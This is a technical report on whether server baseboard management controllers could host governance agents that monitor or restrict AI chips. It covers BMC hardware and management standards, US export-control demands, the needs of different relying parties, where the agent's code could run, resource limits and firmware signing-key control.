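# Baseboard management controllers as hosts for AI compute governance agents

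## What a baseboard management controller is and what it can reach

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small always-on computer on a server's motherboard that monitors and controls the server independently of its main processor. It has its own chip, memory, storage and network connection, and it usually runs its own copy of Linux. Administrators use it to read temperatures, update firmware, and remotely view the server's screen or switch the server off and on. The host is the server's main computer, including its processors, operating system and AI chips.

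People other than a server's owner may want to know what its AI chips are doing, for example if a government licenses such chips or two states agree by treaty to limit them. A governance agent is software that reports on a server's AI chips, or restricts them, on behalf of someone other than the server's operator. The operator is the organisation that runs the server and normally has full administrative access to it. The relying party is whoever acts on the agent's reports, and could be a regulator, a cloud provider, a chip seller or a treaty inspector.

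A governance agent might count the AI chips in a machine, observe when and how heavily they work, or control whether they run, so that a server without permission stays off. The BMC has drawn interest as a place to run this software because almost every AI server already contains one and it works regardless of the host's operating system.

### A second computer inside the server

Most BMCs are built around a chip from ASPEED Technology, a Taiwanese company. Anyone who has a server probably has at least one ASPEED chip in it, according to ServeTheHome's *Aspeed AST2600 Launched as Your Next-Gen BMC*. The clock speeds below come from Patchew's *docs:aspeed*, a documentation patch for software that emulates these chips. The memory sizes come from the server maker Supermicro, which lists the BMC on each generation of its motherboards.

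| ASPEED chip | Main processor cores | Clock speed | Memory on Supermicro boards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AST2400 | one ARM9 | 400 MHz | 1 GB |
| AST2500 | one ARM11 | 800 MHz | 1 GB |
| AST2600 | two Cortex-A7 | 1.2 GHz | 2 or 4 GB |
| AST2700 | four Cortex-A35 | 1.6 GHz | not listed |

The AST2700 is the newest of these. ASPEED sent samples to customers in early 2024 and expected mass production in 2025 (ASPEED Technology, 2024). Even this chip is slow compared with the host's processors, which limits how much extra software a BMC could run.

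The BMC stores its firmware, settings and user accounts on its own flash chip. The security researcher HD Moore points out in his 2026 slides, *Lights Out*, that reinstalling the host's operating system rewrites only the host's disk. Replacing that disk doesn't affect the BMC either.

The controller can sit on a separate card instead of the motherboard. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open hardware designs, has a standard for such a card, the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM). The card takes over the server's usual management, security and control features, according to Antmicro's *Modular open source FPGA SoC DC-SCM 2.1 reference design* (2025). Lenovo and the internet company Cloudflare designed one such card, which Nguyen, Chang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Project Argus DC-SCM 2.0*. It draws less than 20 watts and fits several motherboards. A screw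 and an internal lock hold it in place, and removing it requires opening the server's case. On a server of this design, a technician can remove and replace the part that would host a governance agent.

### Standby power and the order of starting

A server's BMC keeps running when the host is off because the server's power supplies still feed it through a low-power auxiliary line. It stops only when mains power is cut. Moore's slides show the BMC answering on the network before any host firmware has run, and again after the host has shut down.

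For the Lenovo and Cloudflare card, Nguyen and colleagues give the full order of events:

1. The power supplies deliver 12 volts on the auxiliary line, and the card powers up.
2. A separate security chip, the hardware root of trust, checks the signature on its own firmware and then on the BMC's. If the BMC's firmware passes, the chip lets the BMC start. It also checks the firmware that will boot the host.
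3. The BMC reads an identification record from the motherboard. If the record is unfamiliar, the BMC loads a minimal configuration and the sequence halts.
4. If the board is compatible, the card turns on the motherboard's own standby circuits. The host is still off.
5. The BMC grants power to a programmable logic chip (a CPLD) on the motherboard, which then brings up the host's supplies in the right order.

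A request to power on the host can come from several places, such as the button on the front panel. The hardware typically blocks the request until the BMC approves it, so that the BMC can finish its security checks first. Any scheme for gating AI chips through the BMC would build on this step. The card can also cut all power to the motherboard by dropping one signal, as if someone had pulled the board out. Standby power returns when the card restores the signal. The card's designers call this a virtual reseat.

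Designs differ in how they split functions between the BMC and the CPLD. ServeTheHome reports that the AST2700 handles some functions that previously needed a separate CPLD.

### Network, processor and component links

A BMC connects to the network through either a dedicated or a shared port. A dedicated port has its own cable and switch port, so the operator can keep management traffic separate from other traffic. With a shared port, the BMC sends its traffic through the host's network card over an internal link called NC-SI, and the card picks out the BMC's packets by their hardware address and network label. The same chip supports both arrangements, and Moore notes that an administrator can switch between them with a single command. Either way, an agent's reports would have to cross a network the operator runs to reach a relying party.

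Engineers call management through this port out-of-band because it works without the host's operating system. In-band management goes through that operating system, with a program on the host sending requests to the BMC over a link inside the machine. *Server Base Manageability Requirements* (Arm, 2024), which covers servers built on Arm's processor designs, notes that the in-band route uses some of the main processor's time. It adds a third category, side-band, for links on which the BMC queries the processor's management circuitry directly, for instance to read its temperature and power draw. An agent that relied on in-band data would depend on software that the operator can freely replace, whereas out-of-band and side-band data do not pass through that software.

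Several separate links run between the BMC and the host's processor:

- A slow command channel carries in-band requests. On many boards this channel does not authenticate the host, according to Moore.
- A PCIe connection lets the BMC supply the host's graphics output, which is how a remote administrator sees the screen.
- A USB connection carries a virtual keyboard and mouse, and virtual disks from which the host can boot.
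- A serial line carries the host's text console.
- A debugging port called JTAG allows an engineer to inspect memory and step through running code. Arm says that manufacturers must secure it on production machines, either by disabling it or by requiring authentication.

Some designs give the BMC more access to the host. Moore describes a 16-megabyte window on HPE's iLO4, an older controller, through which the BMC can read and write the host's memory without involving any software on the host.

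But these links mostly end at the main processor, while AI training happens mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators. To read from those, the BMC uses the same buses that connect it to network cards, power supplies, fans and temperature sensors. The oldest and most common of these, I2C, carries a few hundred kilobits per second. Its successor, I3C, carries 12.5 megabits per second, and USB 2.0 carries up to 480 megabits per second. Where several devices share an I2C or I3C bus through a multiplexer, the BMC can query only one at a time.

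Supermicro lists GPU monitoring among its BMC's functions, along with power readings and power capping. But the GPU data a BMC can access depends on the server manufacturer. Arm's higher compliance levels specify standard protocols for managing network and storage cards but leave most other devices, including GPUs, to the manufacturer.

Lastly, some connections are single wires. Some of these carry urgent signals, such as an overheating alarm. One common wire, which either side can drive, tells the processor to slow down. The Lenovo and Cloudflare card also has an input for a switch under the server's lid. A small battery powers that circuit, so it can record someone opening the case even while the server is unplugged.

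### The standards: IPMI, Redfish, OpenBMC, MCTP, PLDM and SPDM

The Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI) is the older way of commanding a BMC. Intel led its development, and the first version appeared in 1998 and version 2.0 in 2004. IPMI carries short binary commands, for example to read a sensor, cut the power or choose the disk for the next boot. The BMC can receive them over the network or from the host. The group behind IPMI no longer accepts changes to it, but Arm still requires it on the host's side at every compliance level because many existing tools depend on it.

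Redfish is its modern replacement. DMTF, an industry standards body, published the first version in 2015. A Redfish client sends an ordinary encrypted web request to the BMC and gets back a structured text record describing, for example, the server's processors or power draw. Similar requests change settings or restart the machine. The standard requires very few of the fields in these records, as Arm points out, so two servers can both support Redfish and report quite different information. The 2026.1 version of the data model covers AI accelerators in more depth, but the trade outlet BTW Media cautions that publication does not mean every product has implemented it.

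OpenBMC is open-source, Linux-based firmware for BMCs and has been a Linux Foundation project since 2018. It includes the programs that answer IPMI and Redfish requests, log events and control power. Manufacturers use it directly or build their own products on it.

Components inside the server exchange messages using the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP). It gives each component an address, splits long messages into packets, and works the same way over I2C, I3C, PCIe or USB. In *OpenBMC platform communication channel*, Jeremy Kerr proposed MCTP for OpenBMC partly to avoid IPMI's limits, such as a cap on the number of sensors.

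MCTP only delivers messages. The Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) defines the contents of many of them, with formats for inventory records, sensor readings, control commands and firmware updates. DMTF's *Platform Management Communications Infrastructure (PMCI) Architecture White Paper* (2025) describes Redfish as the interface to outside clients, and MCTP and PLDM as the protocols used between components inside the server. For example, if an administrator requests a GPU's temperature through Redfish, the BMC can send the GPU a PLDM query in an MCTP packet and return the reading in its Redfish reply.

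The GPU supplies its own description in that exchange, and the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) provides a way to check it. A component proves its identity with a cryptographic key and a certificate, and returns signed measurements of its firmware. Signed evidence that an outsider can check is called attestation, and it would be particularly useful to a relying party with no access to the machine. Support for SPDM is fairly recent. Supermicro offers it only on its two latest generations of motherboard, although the previous generation uses the same AST2600 chip.

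### Who writes the firmware

The largest server makers sell BMC firmware under their own names. HPE has Integrated Lights-Out (iLO), Dell has iDRAC, Lenovo has XClarity Controller, and Supermicro has its own line. Many other manufacturers buy theirs from AMI (formerly American Megatrends), which sells its MegaRAC firmware to server makers, not to server users. The BMC's login page shows the manufacturer's brand, so a buyer may never learn that AMI wrote most of the code.

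AMI's current product, MegaRAC OneTree, is in turn based on OpenBMC. AMI has announced that OneTree will run on a card with ASPEED's AST2700 for Intel's next generation of Xeon processors, and that it will be ready when those processors are first powered on. A server of that kind could combine an ASPEED controller, code from OpenBMC's volunteers and member companies, AMI's additions and the manufacturer's settings. Some server operators are also involved. Cloudflare, for example, designed a card with Lenovo that uses OpenBMC directly.

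If OpenBMC or AMI accepted a governance agent's code, the agent could reach many brands of server through ordinary firmware releases, without a separate negotiation over the design of each machine. Mistakes in the code would spread the same way, and BMCs have a poor security record. Acceptance would also not be enough to put the agent into service, because each manufacturer decides which version to ship and when, and each operator decides when to install it.

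## Specifying what the agent must do and for whom

Software that confirms monthly that a chip is still in Malaysia has little in common with software that stops a forbidden training run, even if both run on a BMC. Four relying parties have an obvious use for a governance agent: an export-control authority checking where chips are, a cloud provider reporting large customers, a chip seller enforcing contract terms, and a treaty inspector, though no such treaty exists yet. The most concrete demand today comes from US export controls aimed at China.

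### The legal demand in late 2026

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import the best AI chips could often rent them in a data centre abroad. A US rule restricting this took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, describes the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

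According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced AI chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight each.

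The rule counts data centres together if they share work over a network, and it covers chips whose use changes after export. Data centres already over the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the threshold could still change.

A BMC could supply only some of the evidence for this rule. It may be able to count the GPUs in a server, but it has no record of which company is renting them or where that company's parent is headquartered.

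The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, is closer to what a BMC could do. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. An agent on a BMC would seem to qualify, but so would periodic on-site audits, and Commerce would choose. Rehman objects that audits at predictable times would let a smuggler move chips around before the auditor arrives.

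People disagree about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

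As of 4 December 2026, the bill was not law, but its prospects were good. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that his was the last approval needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text.

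### What published proposals ask of equipment outside the chip

Researchers have proposed many ways to monitor AI chips, and several use equipment outside the chip itself. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, each meant to provide largely independent evidence that a country is keeping to an agreement. One layer uses security features built into AI chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The remaining two are off-chip:

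- Network taps intercept the data that AI chips exchange, and software checks that traffic against the work the operator has declared.
- Analog sensors measure quantities such as power draw, from which an inspector estimates how much computing a site did in total. Separate, physically secured chips re-run samples of the declared work to check that the declarations are accurate and add up to that total.

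The main advantage of the network and sensor approaches is that inspectors could retrofit some versions of both to existing chips. However, nobody has yet shown how to confirm from network traffic that a cluster ran only the claimed workload. The sensor approach needs better estimates of the power a given workload should draw, as well as tamper-proof server enclosures and small computing clusters that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the on-chip and off-chip layers until research on these problems makes substantial progress.

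Like these devices, a BMC sits outside the GPU and is connected to power sensors. Baker and colleagues want devices that both sides have vetted, but the operator administers the BMC and may have chosen its supplier.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come closer to the idea of a BMC agent. They suggest proving chips' locations remotely, using either new AI chips or "a secondary processor added alongside existing chips". They also discuss Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEGs), in which a secure processor beside the AI chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEGs in less than two years and then retrofit it. A BMC is already a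 secondary processor and costs nothing extra to install, but it has no enclosure that responds to tampering.

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to see that none leave. At least for counting chips, any BMC agent has to be better or cheaper than inspectors and cameras.

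*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the broadest survey, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, a common engineering measure of maturity. Some mechanisms appear more than once because their versions differ in maturity.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
| --- | --- |
| Currently deployable (production systems or functional prototypes exist) | Cloud billing records; workload classification with cooperative providers; coarse power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspection; cloud access control; export controls; licensing based on reports |
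| Near-term (needs engineering but no fundamental research) | Workload classification that resists evasion; customer identity checks; software-based location tracking; chip registries; attestation using existing commercial security features; external limits on networking; supply-chain controls |
| Requires R&D (plausible, no working prototype) | Metering on the chip; attestation of workloads; cryptographic proof of training; FlexHEG claims; attestation that withstands determined attackers; hardware off-switches; remote disablement; licensing enforced by hardware |
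| Speculative (concept only) | Approval of training runs by several parties; networking limits built into chips; remote disablement, on political grounds |

None of the 20 mechanisms Ansari rates is an agent hosted on a BMC. Baker and colleagues' six layers don't include one either, and Scher and Thiergart's executive summary doesn't mention BMCs. The closest guide to the idea's readiness is therefore Ansari's ratings of the functions such an agent would perform. Reporting functions such as power monitoring and location tracking score fairly well, but remote disablement scores badly. A BMC can already switch a server off, so the difficulty with disablement is stopping the operator from switching it back on.

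Ansari's analysis of attackers is less encouraging. It divides them into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. Commercial firms are the weakest, and Ansari expects them to attack mainly through software, for example by modifying firmware on devices that check signatures poorly. A BMC agent is firmware or runs on it, so it would be exposed even to the weakest attackers. Ansari also doubts that the performance counters on existing GPUs are good evidence, because their designers intended them for debugging and software can access them through firmware interfaces. An agent that read those counters through the BMC would have the same problem.

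### Four relying parties

**An export-control authority** needs to know whether each exported chip is still where its licence allows. The agent should report each GPU's identity and evidence of its location every few days or weeks. A smuggled chip stays useful for years, so more frequent reports would add little.

Location evidence usually comes from timing. A server at a known position sends the device a cryptographic challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the device is at most 150 kilometres away. An operator can delay a reply to make the device seem more distant, but can't make it seem nearer without a second device or a stolen key. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. In practice, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology,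 a think tank, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to identify most countries, but not to distinguish Singapore from a site just across the strait in Malaysia.

A timed reply from a BMC locates only the BMC, so someone could remove the GPUs and ship them elsewhere while the BMC continues to answer. The agent would have to tie each reply to the signed identity of the GPUs. The signing key also needs protection because anyone who extracts it can fake the location, as Scher and Thiergart warn about keys on AI chips.

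The authority can't assume the buyer will cooperate, because the buyer may be the smuggler. It also has to decide how to respond to a missing report. A server in a warehouse with no mains power can't report, and neither can one that a smuggler has unplugged for shipping, so a missing report would probably have to trigger an inspection.

**A cloud provider** is usually also the operator, so it controls the BMCs, and the party under scrutiny is its customer. Ansari notes that providers already record chip-hours, accelerator types and power draw for billing, and rates these records as deployable now. A governance agent would add little for such a provider. It would be useful to a regulator who doubts the provider's figures, or to a provider that leases machines in someone else's data centre.

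Judging by the November rule, the agent would have to report a running total of each customer's processing performance across all linked sites. The provider needs this total before it hands over the machines that would cross the threshold, so it must update the total whenever it allocates servers. Ansari describes a proposal to warn the provider when usage reaches set fractions of a limit on chip-hours, without access to the customer's data or code. A January 2026 rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 chips also provides a precedent for passing on names. Applicants must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and certain other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

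Customers can evade such totals by splitting their work among providers. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could in theory have hidden the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. An agent inside one provider's servers would detect only that provider's share, even if its reports were accurate.

**A chip seller** can impose monitoring by contract, and Nvidia has begun to. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that buy Nvidia's GPUs and rent them out. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and assesses their location from server telemetry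 and network delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia also reportedly asks neoclouds for customer lists before allocating chips (Faisal, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, 2026).

A seller may care about how its chips are used as well as where they are. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions customers who bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming GPUs and linked them for AI training, in breach of the company's terms. To catch that, an agent would have to report the model of each GPU and how many the operator has connected.

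Weekly reports would probably be enough for a seller, whose strongest sanction is to refuse the next order. That threat makes most operators cooperative, but an operator diverting some of its chips could still install the agent only on the servers it keeps. The seller would have to compare the agent's reports with its own sales records to catch this. A seller also has more to lose than a regulator if the agent shuts down a customer's servers by mistake.

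A treaty inspector has the hardest job. Scher and Thiergart assume that any cheaters will be well-resourced states, which could control the operator, the building and perhaps the company that signs the BMC's firmware. The inspector therefore can't treat a valid signature from that company as proof that the agent can be trusted.

The inspector could use compute accounting. The site declares what its chips did, the inspector verifies as much of the declaration as possible, and the site must then show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours. If the inspector verifies 95% of that, 360,000 chip-hours remain, equivalent to 500 chips running all month. Whether 500 chips matter depends on the treaty and on how many other sites have a similar remainder, since a state could spread one training run across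 many sites.

A BMC agent could help establish the total by recording which chips were present and when they had power. Those records alone would not show what the chips were computing, and classifying workloads from power data is much harder when the operator tries to disguise them. Baker and colleagues concentrate on activity involving thousands of chips over several months, so daily reports would leave time to respond.

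Letting the inspector disable hardware remotely is politically harder than letting it measure how the hardware is used. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement because it would give another country leverage over them, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no power to shut down nuclear facilities remotely. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

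The table below turns these needs into requirements for an agent. The timings are estimates based on how quickly a violation would do harm.

| Requirement | Export-control authority | Cloud provider | Chip seller | Treaty inspector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Every exported chip, including those in storage | All chips rented to each large customer, across linked sites | Every chip sold under the contract | Every AI chip the treaty covers, plus a separate search for undeclared ones |
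| Timeliness | Days to weeks | Before an allocation crosses the threshold | About a week | About a day |
| Resistance to a dishonest operator | High, since the buyer may be a smuggler | Low if the provider runs the BMC; higher if a regulator doubts the provider | Moderate, since most operators want future supply | Very high, since a state may control the operator and the firmware's signer |
| Privacy | Chip identity and approximate location only | Customer identity and usage totals, without access to data or code | Chip and site details; customer lists are commercially sensitive | No exposure of models, data, code or military secrets |
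| Effect on uptime | None from reporting; a missed report should prompt an inspection before any shutdown | None from reporting; the provider can already suspend accounts | Almost no tolerance for mistaken shutdowns | None from reporting; any shutdown needs approval from several parties |

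## Choosing where the agent's code runs

A governance agent can use a BMC without running on it. For example, a relying party could poll BMCs over Redfish from its own computer. To run the agent on the BMC, the relying party could add a program to the firmware or persuade the server's manufacturer to write and sign the code.

| | Outside collector | Service added to the firmware | Vendor's own feature |
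| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the code | The relying party or its contractor | The relying party or its contractor | The server vendor |
| Who must cooperate | The operator, who creates an account and opens a network path | Whoever builds and signs the firmware, and the operator who installs it | The vendor, and the operator who installs the release |
| Access | Whatever the vendor publishes through Redfish and the account's role permits | The BMC's internal sensor, inventory and power services | Everything the vendor's firmware can reach |
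| Who can switch it off | The operator | Anyone with root access to the BMC, and whoever signs the next firmware | The vendor, and the operator if an older release still installs |
| How it is updated | At any time, on the collector's own computer | With a new firmware image | With the vendor's next release |

### Polling from outside

The collector is the easiest arrangement to start with because it needs no new code on the server. A read-only account is enough for reporting, and Supermicro, for example, supports accounts with different roles. One collector can serve several brands of server, although each will need some brand-specific code because Redfish requires so few fields.

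The operator keeps the administrator account, though, and can delete the collector's account or block its address. The collector could also lose its account by accident. Two Dell models can switch between two kinds of BMC firmware, and Dell's *PowerEdge* conversion guide warns that settings do not carry over, so a switch would remove the account until someone recreated it.

False reports are a bigger problem than missing ones, which are at least visible. The operator runs the network and can usually replace the certificate that identifies a BMC to its clients, so it could put another computer in the BMC's place and return invented readings. To rule this out, the collector would need evidence signed by the components themselves, which it could get only from BMCs that pass it on through Redfish. Polling therefore suits a cloud provider reading its own machines much better than it suits a regulator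 who doubts the operator.

### Adding a service to OpenBMC

OpenBMC is in most respects an ordinary Linux system. A system manager named systemd starts background programs, called services, at boot. The services exchange data over D-Bus, a message bus inside the BMC. According to OpenBMC's sensor documentation, each sensor appears on the bus as an object that broadcasts a signal when its reading changes. In OpenBMC's *dbus-sensors*, each type of sensor has its own program, so a bug in one program is unlikely to affect another.

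*Cnuas* (2026), which describes a software emulation of a rack of AI servers, lists the other services an agent would need. Entity Manager supplies the inventory, a power-control service switches the host on and off, and a web server called bmcweb turns the data on the bus into Redfish replies.

Adding an agent would take four steps:

1. A developer writes the program and adds it to the list of packages that make up the firmware image.
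2. A short configuration file tells systemd when to start the program and to restart it after a crash.
3. Whoever controls the firmware builds the image and signs it, and the operator installs it on each BMC.
4. Once running, the agent subscribes to the sensor signals it needs, reads the inventory, signs a report and sends it to the relying party.

An agent on the bus can read sensors that the manufacturer leaves out of its Redfish replies. If no existing service collects a particular GPU reading, the agent would have to query the GPU directly over MCTP.

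Nvidia has already added a service of this kind to NVBMC, its BMC firmware based on OpenBMC. *nvidia-pcm* (2026) describes a D-Bus service that detects which variant of a server it is running on and gives the GPU management programs the right configuration. Nvidia previously built and tested a separate firmware image for each variant. The service is in production, so the engineering is routine. But a regulator, unlike Nvidia, would not control the firmware it was adding to.

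Developers could do much of the early testing without a server. The Cnuas emulation boots a real Linux kernel and OpenBMC's programs on an emulated AST2600 BMC. Power requests sent to that BMC switch a separate emulated machine on and off.

The agent would be easy to stop from inside the BMC. The *D-Bus Sensors Guide*, a developer's tutorial, shows that an administrator can stop a service with one command and prevent it from starting at the next boot with another. Someone with root access could also replace an agent stored in a read-only image without altering the signed image itself. According to OpenBMC's flash documentation, the default layout places a writable filesystem over the whole read-only one, and files in the upper layer take precedence. An alternative layout makes only a few directories writable, but these include the one for system configuration.

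A manufacturer can reduce the risk by denying the operator root access. Dell disabled the root shell by default in its own version of OpenBMC.

### What HPE and Dell allow

HPE's usual firmware, iLO, has no obvious place for a third party's program. Moore found that it came as a single 24 MB image with no filesystem, running on INTEGRITY, a proprietary operating system from Green Hills. An outsider with the source code would still need HPE's signature, because HPE anchors the signing of its current iLO 7 firmware in its own silicon. Dell's iDRAC is also closed, and Dell decides what goes into it. A relying party that wants code on either BMC has to ask the vendor to write it, or at least include it.

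Both companies have offered OpenBMC as an alternative, on different terms. HPE's *OpenBMC* page says customers can run it on select ProLiant servers and switch back to iLO later. HPE expects these customers to have engineers who can maintain and compile the code, and to manage their own signing certificates. Because the operator then controls the BMC's firmware, a relying party could get an agent onto these servers only by persuading each operator to include it, and switching back to iLO would remove the agent.

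Dell kept control of its version, Open Server Manager. It ran only on the "CSP Edition" of two models, the R670 and R770, and only if Dell had enabled it at the factory and the customer had a licence. The hardware accepted only Dell's build of OpenBMC. Dell has now discontinued the product, and its *Open Server Manager built on OpenBMC™ 3.0.2 Release Notes* recommend converting to iDRAC10. An agent for Dell servers will therefore probably have to be an iDRAC feature.

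The prospects are better with manufacturers whose firmware draws on OpenBMC. Moore names Supermicro, Nvidia, H3C and Dell among them, and thinks OpenBMC is probably the future. But a manufacturer that starts from open code can still refuse to sign anyone else's changes to it.

### What fits on an AST2600

The stock firmware's load on the AST2600's two 1.2 GHz cores depends on the number of sensors and on whether someone is using the remote screen, so a cautious design would plan for the agent to use only a small part of one core.

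Memory capacity is less clear. The *AST2700 Enablement Guide*, another developer's tutorial, gives the AST2600's maximum as 2 GB, and Advantech's *SOM-RM10* (2025), a plug-in BMC module, offers up to 2 GB. Supermicro lists "4G" for its newer AST2600 boards, which would be double the maximum if it meant gigabytes. It may mean gigabits, a unit often used for memory chips, in which case those boards have 512 MB.

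Evidence on how much memory the stock firmware uses is old. Tanous (2019) said in *DRAM usage on AST2500 with OpenBMC and Redfish* that the systems he worked on had 512 MB and that he had never wanted more except for debugging. He had also heard that systems with 128 MB struggled. OpenBMC has grown since then. An agent could probably use several hundred megabytes without trouble on a 2 GB board, but it should stay within a few tens of megabytes on a 512 MB board.

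Flash storage is the tightest limit. The figures below for 32 MB and 128 MB chips come from OpenBMC's *phosphor* build settings. The figures for 64 MB chips, which are common on AST2600 systems, come from a tutorial, the *Flash Layout & Optimization Guide*. The guide also gives 16 to 22 MB as the typical size of a compressed system image.

| Flash chip | Read-only system partition | Left after the system image | Writable partition |
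| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 MB | 23 MB | 1–7 MB | 4 MB |
| 64 MB | 44 MB | 22–28 MB | 10 MB |
| 128 MB | 86 MB | 64–70 MB | 32 MB |

The manufacturer's additions to OpenBMC have to fit in the same remaining flash space. Many designs also keep a second copy of the firmware in case an update fails, which roughly halves the space unless the board has a second flash chip. Still, the tutorial puts the SNMP agent, an existing monitoring service, at 200 to 500 KB. A governance agent of similar size would fit on almost any of these boards, and removing the web interface would free another 3 to 5 MB.

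A baseboard management controller can easily sign reports. A digital signature should take milliseconds on a processor of this class, and QEMU's hardware list for the AST2600 includes an engine for hashing and cryptography. Checking a lease, a signed permission to operate that expires unless renewed, takes about as little computation, because the agent verifies one signature and compares the expiry date with the current time.

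The private key that signs the reports should not be stored unprotected in flash. ServeTheHome notes that the AST2600's cores support TrustZone, which separates a small protected area from the main operating system. SecEdge already sells BMC security software that uses TrustZone. On boards that have a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip, the TPM could also hold the key.

A 10 MB writable partition is too small for a long history of GPU readings. Ten eight-byte readings a second from each of eight GPUs come to about 55 MB a day, which would fill the partition in under five hours. Frequent writing also wears out the flash. The agent could instead store a one-kilobyte summary each hour, which adds up to about 9 MB a year, and delete each summary once the relying party confirms receipt.

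A large classifier is not feasible. A model with a billion parameters needs about 1 GB even at one byte per parameter, which is half the memory the chip supports and many times its flash. A classifier with a few thousand parameters would fit, but the relying party could run a better one on its own computers if the operator agreed to send the data. The newer AST2700, with 64-bit cores and support for up to 8 GB of memory, loosens these limits, but the same conclusions broadly hold.

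### Who holds the signing keys

Whoever can sign BMC firmware can sign a version without the agent. Who holds that signing authority matters more than which hosting arrangement the relying party picks, because both kinds of agent that run on the BMC depend on it.

On the AST2600, more than one key is involved. Engel (2019), in *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC*, set out a design that developers at IBM built for the company's Power10 servers and contributed to OpenBMC:

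1. The chip loads a small first-stage program and checks its signature against a public key in memory that the manufacturer can write only once.
2. The first stage checks the main bootloader against another key. This key is either part of the first stage or stored in a small separate memory chip.
3. The main bootloader checks the Linux kernel and the initial files it needs to start.

An owner can replace the key in the separate memory chip after moving a jumper on the board. The key for the first stage never changes, so the vendor keeps control of that stage, but the owner can take over everything after it, including the part of the system that would contain the agent. The first stage records in the TPM which key it used and where the jumper was, so a relying party that trusts the TPM can detect the change. The chain Engel describes also ends with the kernel and its initial files, so the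 main filesystem, where the agent would sit, needs a further check.

**If the vendor holds the keys**, as HPE does for iLO and Dell for iDRAC, the operator can't build its own firmware that omits the agent. It could still decline to install the release that introduces the agent, or go back to an earlier one, unless the BMC enforces a minimum version. The relying party also has to trust the vendor indefinitely. That is reasonable for a chip seller that writes its own BMC firmware, as Nvidia does. An export-control authority can probably trust the vendor too if it has jurisdiction over it. A treaty inspector can't, since a state may control the vendor.

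**If the operator holds the signing keys**, the agent stays only as long as the operator wants it. Large data-centre companies have good reason to want this control, since it lets them fix flaws without waiting for a vendor. The Open Compute Project requires that secure boot permit a complete transfer of control, for instance by replacing the supplier's keys with the customer's. Huawei's Kunpeng server boards allow signing to be delegated. Kunpeng's *Secure Boot Application for Partners' BMC* describes a BMC mode in which a signature over the partner's root certificate lets the partner sign its own firmware. The chain of trust remains intact, but the partner decides what the firmware contains.

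**A joint arrangement** would require more than one signature on the firmware. Hillier and Zhang, two Nvidia engineers, proposed something close to this in the Open Compute Project's design for Device Ownership Transfer. The owner adds a signature to the vendor's, and the device runs only firmware that passes both checks. Neither party can then replace the firmware alone, so an operator couldn't remove an agent that the vendor had included. However, the design lets the owner set the minimum firmware version. For governance, someone else would have to set it, because the operator might otherwise reinstall a release that predates the agent.

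A relying party could also hold a key itself. Hillier and Zhang use a code key to check firmware and a lock key to authorise changes to the code key. They suggest a data-centre tenant could hold the code key while the owner holds the lock key. If a regulator held the code key instead of the tenant, it would have to sign every new firmware version. But the operator could use the lock key to release the device, which after a power cycle would go back to accepting firmware with only the vendor's signature.

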